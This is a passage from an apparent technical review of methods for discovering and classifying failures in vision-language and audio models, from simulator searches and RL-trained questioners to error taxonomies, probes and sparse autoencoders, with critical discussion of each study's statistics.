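| 30% | 16.3% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 99.0% |

The effect of these false positives depends on how many real failure modes there are. Suppose a search tests 200 combinations, of which five have a true failure rate of 80%, 40 have a rate of 30% and the rest almost never fail. About 4.7 of the five and 6.5 of the 40 will reach the threshold. On a retest of the same model, these 11 or so combinations will fail about 51% of the time on average. Replacing the five with 60 combinations that have a true rate of 95% would raise that average to about 89%. Severe failures were rare indoors, so combinations that reached the threshold by chance made up more of the list there than in driving, where there were enough severe failures to fill it.

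Choosing ten candidates per search probably made the indoor figures worse. In the Gaussian-process search, only two of the 200 combinations (1%) reached the threshold for GLM-4.6V-Flash, a smaller open model. If the ten that the team retested came from this search, at least eight had never qualified as failure modes.

Chance can't explain every case. In the beam search, 8.4% of indoor combinations reached the threshold of three failures in five trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the retested ones failed only 2.2% of the time. A combination with a true failure rate of 2.2% would reach that threshold about once in 10,000 attempts. Something else, such as the generated pictures, probably differed between the search and the retest.

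Taking ten samples per combination during the search also reduced the number of findings. For Gemini 3 Flash indoors, the share reaching the threshold in beam search fell from 24.7% to zero. The main results give 13.2% instead of 24.7% for what appears to be the same setting, another sign that these figures are unstable. With a fixed budget, taking more samples also halves the number of combinations the search can try, so the drop may not be due entirely to fewer false positives.

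It is more efficient to search with five samples and then retest only the promising combinations. Retesting ten of them on 20 new samples each takes 200 more answers, a fifth of the original budget. A combination with a true rate of 30% would pass both stages less than once in 1,000 attempts. The retest must exclude the original five samples, because the search selected the combination for doing badly on them.

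### Failures that transfer, and answers in dispute

The driving failures that Revelio found for one model often affected others. Chaudhary and colleagues tested four other models on scenes with the ten worst combinations from the Gaussian-process search on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 76.0% of these scenes, compared with 17.1% of scenes with random combinations. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the figures were 86.0% and 26.8%. Indoor failures transferred less well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 30.5% of the selected indoor scenes and 0.7% of the random ones.

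Transfer is useful because a developer can start testing a new model with known problem scenes. But transfer doesn't necessarily mean the models share a visual weakness, since they could all fail because a question is ambiguous.

Many of the worst driving combinations include a barrier or debris in the car's lane 15 to 25 metres ahead. The expected answer is to slow down, but that option describes a hazard "not immediately in my path". The emergency stop option describes an object in the lane "within a few meters". Neither description exactly fits an obstacle in the lane at that distance. Choosing to continue is clearly a mistake, but whether an emergency stop is an error is debatable. The failure rate counts both answers equally, although only continuing leads to a crash.

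The team checked its driving rules against 200 simulated scenes, and the rules matched the outcome every time. This shows that the rules fit the simulator's physics, but not that the options are clearly worded.

The indoor answers are less certain. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 kitchen pictures, including 21 where the model's answer had been counted as wrong. In four of the 21, the picture didn't match what the rule assumed. For example, a tipped glass had no visible spill. In another seven, the expected answer was debatable. Under the rules, for example, a covered electrical outlet near a toddler poses no risk of shock, but the cover was hard to see in several pictures. More than half of the apparent errors were doubtful, and this doubt extends to the worst indoor findings, where combinations of a toddler and a covered outlet appear repeatedly.

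### When conditions combine

Searching for combinations is most useful if conditions interact, since otherwise testing each one separately would be enough. To measure interaction, Chaudhary and colleagues calculated an average failure rate F for each concept, over all tested combinations that included it. If A and B caused failures independently, the expected failure rate for both together would be

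F(A) + F(B) − F(A) × F(B)

Gemini 3 Flash failed 65.0% of the time on scenes with a distant barrier and cloudy weather, compared with an expected 49.4%. It failed much less often than expected on other pairs of conditions. For example, it failed 5.7% of the time on scenes with a nearby obstruction and a traffic cone, compared with an expected 39.7%. Perhaps the cone makes the danger more obvious.

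These comparisons rest on few scenes. Four combinations included the barrier and clouds, and seven included the obstruction and cone, with five samples each.

The expected rate is also probably too high, because F(A) includes failures caused by everything else in the scenes with A, possibly including B. Suppose every scene fails 25% of the time, whatever it contains. The formula then gives an expected rate of 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 43.75%, so any pair would appear to prevent failures even though no concept has any effect. This bias could create or exaggerate the apparent benefit of adding a cone. It also makes harmful pairs harder to detect, so the result for barriers and clouds is more credible, but that result needs many more samples. A cleaner test would compare matched scenes with neither condition, each one alone and both together.

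### Training a model to ask hard questions

Revelio can test only the conditions on its list. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, used reinforcement learning to avoid the need for one. They trained one vision-language model, the questioner, to write questions about photographs that another model answers wrongly. A third model checked the questions and answers. The questioner's reward for each question was

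reward = a × (d₁ + d₂) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and a and b are constants. A valid question must be clear, stand on its own, depend on the picture and have one unambiguous answer. The term d₁ is high when a question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same picture. The term d₂ depends on the question's opening words and equals 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of earlier failures on questions that began the same way. For example, d₂ drops to 0.1 after nine failures on questions starting with "How many".

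An untrained questioner made a small Qwen model fail on 32.2% of valid questions. The best comparison method without reinforcement learning reached 39.9%, and the trained questioner reached 47.6%. When Jain and colleagues removed d₁ and d₂, the rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner relied on a few templates and covered fewer skills. A high failure rate can therefore indicate that a method keeps finding the same weakness.

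The failure rate also depends on both the questioner and the model that answers. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 29.4% of questions from a questioner with 3 billion parameters and 39.0% from one with 7 billion. The tests covered only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method works on leading models.

Gemini 3 Flash judged the final results. People agreed with 80% of its judgements about whether a question was valid and 75% of those about whether an answer was wrong. If the judge wrongly rejected a quarter of all correct answers, a perfect model would appear to fail 25% of the time. The comparison between methods is more reliable because the same judge scored them all, but the trained questioner wrote more complicated questions, which may also be harder to judge. One question refers to the traffic light "south-west of the stop sign above it", although a photograph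 normally doesn't show which way is north.

A list of wrongly answered questions does not by itself identify failure modes. Jain and colleagues used language models to sort the questions by the skills they require, such as recognising signs or detecting damage. These labels are broad, and someone would still have to test whether the model fails on new pictures that need the same skill.

### Changing the picture and the words

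Another approach is to take a question that the model answers correctly and make small changes to the picture, the text or both. In *VLTEST*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) did this to find failures that appear only when both change. Their program alters colours and textures in the picture and rephrases the text. In one example, a model correctly said that the doughnuts in a photograph were brown. It gave the same answer when the program changed only their shading or only the wording of the question, but said "yellow" when the program changed both.

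Every such failure comes with four matched tests: the original, the changed picture, the changed text, and both changes together. The model must get the first three right. Revelio's analysis of combined conditions lacks this kind of comparison.

Even with four tests, a joint failure doesn't prove that the changes interact. Suppose the model scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one in the original. Changing only the picture reduces this lead by 2 points, and changing only the text reduces it by 1.5, so the model still answers correctly in both cases. If the effects add up, making both changes reduces the lead to 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model gives the wrong answer. Among the failures for which Duan and colleagues could make this calculation, 83.5% fitted the additive explanation and the other 16.5% needed an interaction.

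Editing an input can change the correct answer as well as the model's answer. A judge model therefore first checks whether the original answer is still correct, without seeing the tested model's reply. It then checks whether the reply is wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the suspected failures. In most of the others, the correct answer had changed. People agreed with 89–95% of the failures it reported, depending on the task and the type of failure.

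The method can take 2,000 answers from the tested model for each picture and text, with 1,000 for single changes and 1,000 for joint ones. On four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found 112 to 250 joint failures per 1,000 joint tests. Most of these tests are variations on the same few dozen or hundred originals, so 100 failures may reflect one weakness. Each failure is also a single error close to a known input. Engineers can use these failures to check that a new version gives the right answer, but they don't directly reveal that a condition such as rain or a hidden pedestrian causes errors.

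### A running list of weaknesses

In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) used a search for failures to train a small vision-language model for phones. A larger model, the teacher, receives a picture and a list of the small model's known weaknesses, and writes up to four questions that target them. The small model answers, and the teacher grades the answers. After each round, the teacher uses the new failures to rewrite the list. The program draws pictures more often from sources on which the small model has been failing, but always takes some from other sources.

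The researchers started the list with 13 suspected weaknesses, including one for misreading prices, times and small numerals. The teacher made that entry more specific by adding errors it had encountered, such as reading "35%" as "39". Over 300 rounds, the teacher also added 24 new entries, including misreading stem-and-leaf plots and inventing text.

Of 17,811 graded answers, 78.3% were wrong or only partly right. The teacher's questions targeted the small model's weak points, so this is not its usual failure rate.

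All 24 new entries appeared by round 51. The next 10,872 graded questions produced none, even though the program was still finding many failures. The search may have found the main weaknesses its pictures could expose. It may also have reached the limit of what the teacher could recognise, since the same teacher wrote the questions, graded the answers and sorted the failures into a fixed set of 19 labels. As Hashmi and colleagues point out, the loop can't find failures that the teacher can't detect. Using a different teacher or a new collection of pictures would help distinguish these explanations.

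The findings did help with training. Hashmi and colleagues trained some versions of the same model on examples aimed at the weaknesses and others on random samples of the same size. On documents and text in images, the best targeted version averaged 72.5, up from 70.9 for the starting model, while the best random version averaged 70.3. On the other three groups of skills, the targeted version stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model.

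### Choosing a method

A team with many labelled pictures can start with slice discovery, which needs few or no new answers from the model being tested. If the conditions of concern are rare or dangerous to photograph, a simulator is more useful. When nobody knows which conditions to list, it makes sense to let another model write the questions, but the team then has to check the judge as well as the model being tested.

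| Method | Main cost | Realism | What people must choose | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Labelled pictures | Real pictures | A collection of phrases for naming groups | Existing labels, which may contain errors |
| MultiMon | Comparing many sentences | Ordinary captions | A collection of sentences | None needed, but a second encoder must notice the difference in meaning |
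| Revelio | 1,000 answers and 3–4 hours per search | Simulated roads and generated kitchens | About 30 concepts, plus rules | Rules; 11 of 21 reviewed indoor errors were doubtful |
| Trained questioner | Training one model and running a judge | Real photographs, some contrived questions | Criteria for a valid question | A judge; people agreed with 75% of its verdicts on answers |
| VLTest | Up to 2,000 answers per original picture and text | Edited photographs and reworded text | Limits on how far edits may go | A judge; people agreed with 89–95% of reported failures |
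| VisionPsy-Nano loop | 18,148 questions in 300 rounds | Pictures from existing datasets | 13 starting weaknesses and 19 labels | The teacher that wrote the questions |

The percentages in the last column measure different things. VLTest's figure covers only the failures it reported, while the 75% for the trained questioner covers verdicts on answers in general. Neither measures how many real failures the judge missed.

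Some of these methods could also make up for each other's weaknesses. VLTest's judge checks the right answer before it is given the model's reply. A similar check in Revelio could discard a kitchen picture with no visible spill before it is counted as a failure. Slice discovery could supply Revelio with concepts its designers hadn't thought of, and Revelio could then create enough new scenes to test whether each concept really matters.

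## Sorting failures by type and cause

A search for failures can return hundreds of wrong answers, and a team has to sort them before deciding what to fix. The team can sort them by symptom (what the output gets wrong), by stage (where in the system the information was lost) or by trigger (which conditions cause the failure). Each method can group the same wrong answers differently.

### One wrong answer, three classes

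In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-6 Sol a picture of a robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air and asked what would need to happen for it to move by itself. The model answered that the robot needed power and a program telling its motors to turn the wheels. The correct answer was that someone has to turn the robot over.

| Basis | Class of the robot error | How to check | Main use |
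|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Omission: the answer leaves out the robot's position | Compare the answer with the picture | Judging how serious the error is |
| Stage | Either the model never registered that the robot was upside down, or it did and answered from general knowledge about robots | Ask whether the wheels touch the floor, or train a probe | Choosing which part to repair |
| Trigger | A familiar object in an unusual position | Compare failure rates on upright and upside-down robots | Predicting which new pictures will cause failures |

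Symptoms are the easiest to record because recording them requires only the picture and the output. The nine concepts in the AMVICC comparison, such as count and position, describe symptoms. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses symptoms to separate serious errors from minor ones. It has 10,718 checks for descriptions of 1,038 detailed pictures. About four checks per picture cover essential facts, and a description that fails any of these scores zero. A model that gets each essential fact right 90% of the time, independently, would pass all four checks only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

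To identify a trigger, a team needs to compare how often a condition occurs in failures and in successes. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a program that groups a robot's recorded failures without fixed categories and reports each group's share of all failures. That share alone doesn't identify a trigger, because a condition found throughout a group may be just as common when the robot succeeds, like the snow in the stop-sign example.

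An older scheme sorts failures by whether someone caused them on purpose. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack, such as corrupting the training data, and six kinds of accidental failure, such as poor performance on noisy or tilted images. The paper label reading "iPod" that made CLIP misclassify an apple would have the same effect whether a prankster or a shop assistant put it there. But intent matters for estimating risk, because an engineer can estimate how often rain or noise occurs, but an attacker can choose the rarest input that works and use it every time.

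Many schemes mix types of failure with their causes. Siva Kumar and colleagues list "incomplete testing" as an accidental failure, though it is something developers do, not something the system does. The audio survey's scheme includes both a symptom, invented sounds, and an explanation, neglect of the audio.

### Asking the model what it noticed

One way to find the stage at which a model failed is to ask it follow-up questions. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) had nine models from 2017 to 2025 describe 200 pictures. If one of the five newer models left out an important object, they asked whether it could see an object at that place and then what the object was. They counted the omission as a detection error if the model saw nothing there, a recognition error if it gave the wrong name, and a scene-understanding error if it named the object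 correctly.

The follow-up question can change the result because it directs the model to part of the image. A model that overlooked a flashlight at first may find it when asked what a person is holding, and its detection error would then count as a scene-understanding error.

The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost none of these errors, but they sometimes relied on different parts of a picture than people did. Murlidaran and Eckstein measured this by covering a third of each picture at a time and comparing how much the descriptions changed. This gives only three values per picture, so a model could easily differ from people by chance.

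### Eleven causes of failure

Models still often fail on questions that require more than description. Humanity's Sixth Sense tests them on inferences that people make from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, of which 522 passed three rounds of review (288 with images and 234 with videos). Reviewers rejected tasks that could be solved with a close-up of the right area.

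People got 93.1% right, while the best model in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has since scored 55.4% on Scale Labs' leaderboard, but its 1.8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error of about four points.

Guo and colleagues then sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models, giving each failure one main cause.

| Family | Cause | Failures | Share of image failures | Share of video failures |
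|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misidentified an object, person or role | 1,702 | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| Perception | Misjudged size, distance or fit | 1,048 | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| Perception | Misread which way something faces | 1,031 | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| Perception | Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 776 | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Inference | Missed the decisive cue | 1,826 | 15.2% | 28.1% |
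| Inference | Misread motion or sequence | 678 | 3.8% | 12.4% |
| Inference | Misread a hidden quantity from its visible traces | 634 | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Inference | Misread intent, feeling or relationship | 373 | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| Reasoning | Misjudged a line of sight | 219 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Reasoning | Converted to the wrong viewpoint | 120 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Reasoning | Misjudged a consequence or a condition in the question | 115 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

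Perception errors account for 53% of the failures, errors in inferring what the scene only implies for 41%, and reasoning errors for 5%. In the other 51 cases, the model gave no definite answer. Perception errors make up 66% of the failures on images, while inference errors make up 57% of those on videos.

The largest category, missing the decisive cue, explains little because almost any wrong answer misses the cue that leads to the right one. The answer about the upside-down robot could belong there, but it could also count as misreading which way something faces.

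### Who assigned the labels

Claude Opus 5 assigned every label. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, but not the picture or the model's reasoning. It often had little evidence to work from, since GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 40 tokens. It was one of the 24 models, so it also labelled its own failures.

Guo and colleagues don't report how often a second labeller would choose the same cause. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa:

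κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 wrong answers into perception and inference errors and agree on 80. If each chooses "perception" 70% of the time, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, so their agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect.

The paper's kappas of 0.914 to 0.946 measure how closely three AI judges agree on whether an answer is right or wrong. The judges' task was easier than Claude Opus 5's because they could compare the answer with a correct one, whereas Claude Opus 5 had no correct cause to compare with.

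*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) suggests caution in sorting errors by type. GPT-5 inserted a single error into each of a set of written solutions to problems with pictures, and twelve models had to say whether the error was one of perception, knowledge, reasoning or understanding the question. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 66.7% correct, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 61.0%, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%. In a pilot with 300 examples, human labelling reached a kappa of 0.796. Real failures may be harder to classify, because Shi and colleagues discarded ambiguous examples and allowed only one error in each solution.

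Claude Opus 5 is newer and may do better. But if one in eight of the failures it attributed to perception were really failures of inference, the two families would be about equal. The finding that reasoning errors are rare is more reliable, though a labeller that can't see the model's reasoning may also miss some of them.

Sorting only wrong answers also misses errors that don't make the final answer wrong. *Do You See Me* (2025) reports visual perception errors in 29.0% of responses with correct final answers.

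### Failures that models share

On the 503 tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models had the same cause, and 90% had a cause in the same family. Guo and colleagues conclude that the failures are systematic across models. Similarly, Revelio's driving failures carried over from one model to others.

However, Claude Opus 5 received the same question and correct answer for every model that failed a task. One question asks whether the letter "T" on a Walmart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. The correct answer is no, so every model that gave a definite answer and failed said yes, and Claude Opus 5 had little basis for assigning them different causes. The 80% figure may therefore reflect the tasks as much as the models.

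More direct evidence would come from comparing the wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for text questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors.

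Some of that agreement occurs because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to a particular wrong answer. It reports the result as a kappa, where zero means two models share wrong answers as often as expected by chance. Researchers could apply the same method to Humanity's Sixth Sense after grouping answers with the same meaning.

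A second model is a weaker check on the first when both make the same errors. Examining the models' internal states may not solve this problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) trained probes on language models to judge whether claims were true. The probes' errors were at least as correlated across models as the errors in the models' own answers. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

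### Testing a cause by trying to remove it

Guo and colleagues also gave four models tools to crop, enlarge and resample the pictures and videos. Closer inspection should often fix failures caused by poor perception. With the tools, failures across the four models fell from 944 to 759, and most perception and inference causes became 19–37% less common.

Mistaking overlap for alignment was the exception, with 102 failures without tools and 101 with them. Enlarging a flat picture doesn't add information about depth. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered without tools that a falling light bulb would land behind a man. With tools, it measured the bulb's position in pixels, drew a vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It considered and rejected the possibility that the bulb was hanging behind him.

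The tools repaired 24% of the original depth failures, but the total stayed the same because as many new ones appeared. The result is still good evidence that depth errors differ from the rest.

The same test casts doubt on the division between perception and inference. Guo and colleagues say that looking again repairs perception, but inference failures fell by more (29%, from 357 to 252) than perception failures did (17%, from 537 to 446). Many "inference" failures, especially missed cues, apparently began when the model overlooked something visible. In some cases the model also reasoned much more when it had the tools, so looking again may not explain all of the improvement.

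### Failing to see or failing to know

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used tests to define their failure labels. They asked four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, factual questions about pictured people, places, logos, paintings and species. They first removed every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank image.

For each picture, the researchers first used four yes/no questions to check whether the model recognised the subject. The model had to accept the correct name and reject three wrong ones of the same type, so a model that always answered "yes" would fail. They then compared the results with the model's answer to the factual question. If the model had recognised the subject but answered wrongly, they asked the factual question again with the name included.

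For example, a model recognised a moth in a picture as a pale tussock, which is native to Europe and Asia, but placed its native range on the East Coast of North America. If the model answers correctly once the question names the moth, it has the fact but didn't retrieve it when shown the picture. If it still fails, Vo and colleagues label the fact unknown.

Unknown facts were usually the largest group, at 51–64% of the species questions and about 37% of the others. Naming the subject fixed 13–21% of questions in both sets, and models failed to recognise the subject in 6–26%. However, the recognition check may be too easy, because a model could reject three random insects without identifying the species of moth. Some recognition failures would then count as failures to retrieve a fact.

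The team also created failures by blurring, compressing or adding noise to pictures until the model stopped recognising the subject. They then trained probes to predict the result of each check from the model's internal states before it began to answer. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve. A perfect probe scores 100, and guessing scores roughly the percentage of cases in the class the probe is meant to detect.

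| What the probe predicts | Best probe, average of four models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| If not, whether image damage is the reason | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| If it does, whether it will answer correctly | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| If it answers wrongly, whether naming the subject would help | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe's score of 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because the probe could succeed by detecting blur or noise. Every picture in one class had artificial damage, and none in the other did.

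Vo and colleagues describe the signal in the last row as weak, but the guessing level there is puzzling. Naming the subject helped with roughly three in ten of these failures, so guessing should score about 30 unless the team balanced the two classes. Another of their probes scored only 33.2, which is plausible if guessing scores 30 but oddly low if it scores 50. If 30 is correct, the signal is stronger than they conclude.

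They used the predictions to choose a repair before the model answered, with GPT-5 as a helper:

- For a damaged image, GPT-5 generated a clearer version.
- For an unrecognised subject, it named and briefly described the subject.
- For a fact the model had but didn't retrieve, it rewrote the question to include the name the model itself had given.
- For an unknown fact, it supplied relevant facts.

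Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points after the repairs, for example from 6.3% to 45.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B on species. But this doesn't show that the diagnoses were right. Supplying facts contributed the largest share of the gain in most settings, and facts can reveal the answer whatever caused the failure. Vo and colleagues didn't compare their repairs with ones chosen at random or with supplying facts for every question. They also caution that their labels are not causal ground truth.

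### When a category is a real cause

Agreement between labellers does not establish the cause of a failure. Two people who read the same correct answer may both decide that a model "missed the cue" without knowing why.

Trying every repair on every category would give stronger evidence. Suppose sharpening the picture repairs 60% of the failures labelled "damaged image" and 5% of those labelled "unretrieved fact", while naming the subject repairs 10% of the first group and 70% of the second. The labels would then separate failures that respond to different repairs. If each repair worked equally well on both groups, the distinction would be of little use, even if people applied the labels consistently.

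Researchers can also try to produce the failure. Vo and colleagues' damaged images did so, since the model recognised each subject before the damage but not afterwards. A similar experiment could test the depth errors in Humanity's Sixth Sense. A photographer could place a stop sign either directly below a shop's letter "T" or several metres in front of it, and photograph each arrangement from positions where the two line up in the picture and positions where they don't. If a model says the letter would hit the sign whenever they line up, wherever the sign stands, the alignment is causing the error.

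The category should also predict failures on new pictures. Someone who hasn't seen any model's answers could mark which pictures contain a misleading overlap. If models fail no more often on those pictures than on otherwise similar ones, the label describes past errors without explaining them.

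## Do analyses built for language models transfer?

Researchers used text-only language models to develop many of the methods for tracing a failure to its cause. Whether a method transfers to images or sound depends partly on which part of the system they apply it to. A vision-language model contains a language model, so text methods have a good chance of working on that part. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the encoder, which turns a picture or recording into vectors and doesn't have to produce words.

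### Reading image tokens as words

A language model multiplies its final internal state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the states of earlier layers. If h is a state and w_v is the row of the matrix for token v, then token v's score is w_v · h. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the state. The method assumes that earlier layers store information in much the same format as the last one.

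Veikherman and colleagues use this method to probe for unused evidence. In their example, a picture of a plate, the image tokens covering the plate produced uninformative words in the early layers, but "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards.

The logit lens often fails on image tokens because the unembedding matrix it uses is designed to predict the next token, not to describe the current one. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a picture of written words. On the patch containing "couch", the logit lens gave "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of the word.

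Their alternative compares an image token with words in context. They ran about three million captions through the language model and stored its internal states for individual words at eight layers. They then looked for the stored states most similar to each image token. A patch of a clock tower, for example, matched "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

Across 15 vision-language models, this method made 68% of image tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens. GPT-5 judged the results and agreed substantially with people (a kappa of 0.68 on 1,020 cases). A token counted as interpretable if at least one of five words fit something in the picture, even outside that token's patch, so the 68% is not the share of patches the method describes correctly.

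Image tokens in the first layers were most similar to word states from the middle of the language model, around layers 8 to 16. The logit lens compares them with the output layer, which helps explain why it works so badly in the early layers.

With the new lens, only 33–35% of tokens initially appeared interpretable in two larger models. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few stored words that were the closest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed the problem and raised the share to roughly 50–80%. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports a similar effect with the logit lens. Patches decoded to commas and words like "a" and "in", but after the researchers removed a component common to text, the patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

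An unreadable token may therefore still contain the detail needed to answer a question. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that 84.4% of one model's errors involved unused evidence, but the true share would be higher if their probe missed some of that evidence. A readable token also doesn't prove that the model uses the detail, and Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words they found affect the model's answers.

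The method can also work for sound inside a language model, as in the study that found the names of sounds in Qwen2.5-Omni's internal states even though the model left them out of its descriptions. It can't be applied directly to an encoder such as DINOv2, which has no vocabulary.

### Splitting internal states into features

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting each state h as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

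f = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here f lists the strength of each feature, σ sets most of these strengths to zero, and ĥ is the reconstructed state. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², usually with a penalty or a fixed limit on the number of active features. The method assumes that a state is close to a sum of a few directions, each with a meaning people can recognise.

A researcher can often name a text feature by reading the words that activate it, but naming an image or audio feature requires working out what the activating patches or moments have in common. Audio generators need a further step because, according to *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), sound is so dense that another network typically has to compress it first.

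In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the encoders of Whisper and HuBERT, a model that learns from speech without transcripts. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time. Some features responded to laughter or whispering, and others to the start or end of speech. But a program that named features from audio captions gave the label "a man is speaking" to a feature that responded to the sound "ba".

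The team reports that over half the features reappeared when they repeated the training with a different random start. The share varied by layer in HuBERT, where it was 7% in the first layer, 70% in the tenth and 51% in the last. Fewer than 3% of HuBERT's features had a match in Whisper, so a feature linked to a failure in one model may not exist in another.

Concepts were also spread over many features. Removing tens of features can be enough to erase a concept such as gender or occupation from a text language model, but erasing the spoken letter "A" from a speech model's states required removing 1,152. Recognition of the other vowels held up until the team had removed more than 27% of all features, so the features did separate "A" from the other vowels, but only coarsely.

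Sparse features can still be useful for correcting a model's behaviour. Aparin and colleagues compared them with the raw internal states of Whisper. The two predicted about equally well which noise clips would produce invented text. On a combined test set, where guessing would score 0.5, the raw states scored 0.76 and the features 0.74 for Whisper small, while the raw states scored 0.77 and the features 0.80 for large-v3. The features were much better for changing the model's behaviour. Adjusting them in the last encoder layer of Whisper small cut the share of noise clips with invented text from 72.6% to 14.1%, while shifting the raw states in that layer cut it only to 65.6%.

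The autoencoder itself caused part of the repair's damage to Chinese recognition. In Whisper small, passing the states through the autoencoder without adjusting any features raised the character error rate on one test from 22.0% to an average of 30.4% across layers. Adjusting features in the last layer raised the error rate to 79.0%.

### How good are the features?

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a network's states almost perfectly without finding features that people understand. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts a test from language models to measure how understandable the features are in vision encoders. A captioning model describes each patch of an image. A language model takes the captions for five images, along with the feature's strength in each patch, and generates a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. It then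 uses that hypothesis to predict the feature's strength in ten new images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

Across 27 combinations of encoder, autoencoder and image collection, the autoencoders reproduced 89–99% of the variation in the encoders' states, but the interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A comparable study of text reported a score of about 0.15, so image features are not clearly harder to interpret than text features, although the two studies used different language models. More common quality measures, such as sparsity, did not predict the new interpretability score.

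The evidence that the score matches human judgement is limited. Sixteen people interpreted two features, and their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 on 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used pictures in which people had labelled attributes. They matched each attribute with a small group of features, because a label such as "striped belly" may correspond to one feature that responds to stripes and another that responds to bellies. They created pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Their two measures were the only ones they tested that reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

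Larger autoencoders matched more labels but could respond less reliably when a single attribute changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that larger autoencoders contained more features with a single meaning. The results are compatible because that earlier study measured whether the pictures that activate a feature resemble each other. A feature that responds to forest backgrounds could pass that test but fail to respond when only the bird changes.

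These doubts also apply beyond images. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of the autoencoder with random values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did slightly better at editing a model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A plausible list of features is therefore weak evidence about what a network computes. Changing the picture or the feature and measuring the effect is a stronger test.

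### Applying a direction found in text to a picture

Researchers can find a direction for a concept such as dogs by taking a language model's average state on text about dogs and subtracting its average state on ordinary text. Adding this direction to the model's state makes the model more likely to write about dogs. The same direction would work on pictures if a dog in a picture shifted the image tokens in the same way.

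*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sparse features learned only from text also apply to image tokens inside vision-language models. Image tokens came to fit the text features in later layers of models built on Gemma, but not in models built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. When the researchers added a term to the connector's training that penalised image tokens the text features couldn't reconstruct, the share of active features that matched something in the picture more than tripled on average.

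They could then subtract the direction for an object from the tokens covering it, or replace it with another, for example to make the model describe a running dog as a cat. This worked 35% better for removing objects and 47% better for replacing them than the best methods based on vision features alone. But an object's feature doesn't always activate most strongly on the object itself. In a small Gemma model, the token that most strongly activated the feature was inside the object's bounding box 92.7% of the time with DINOv2 as the encoder, but only 20.1% with CLIP.

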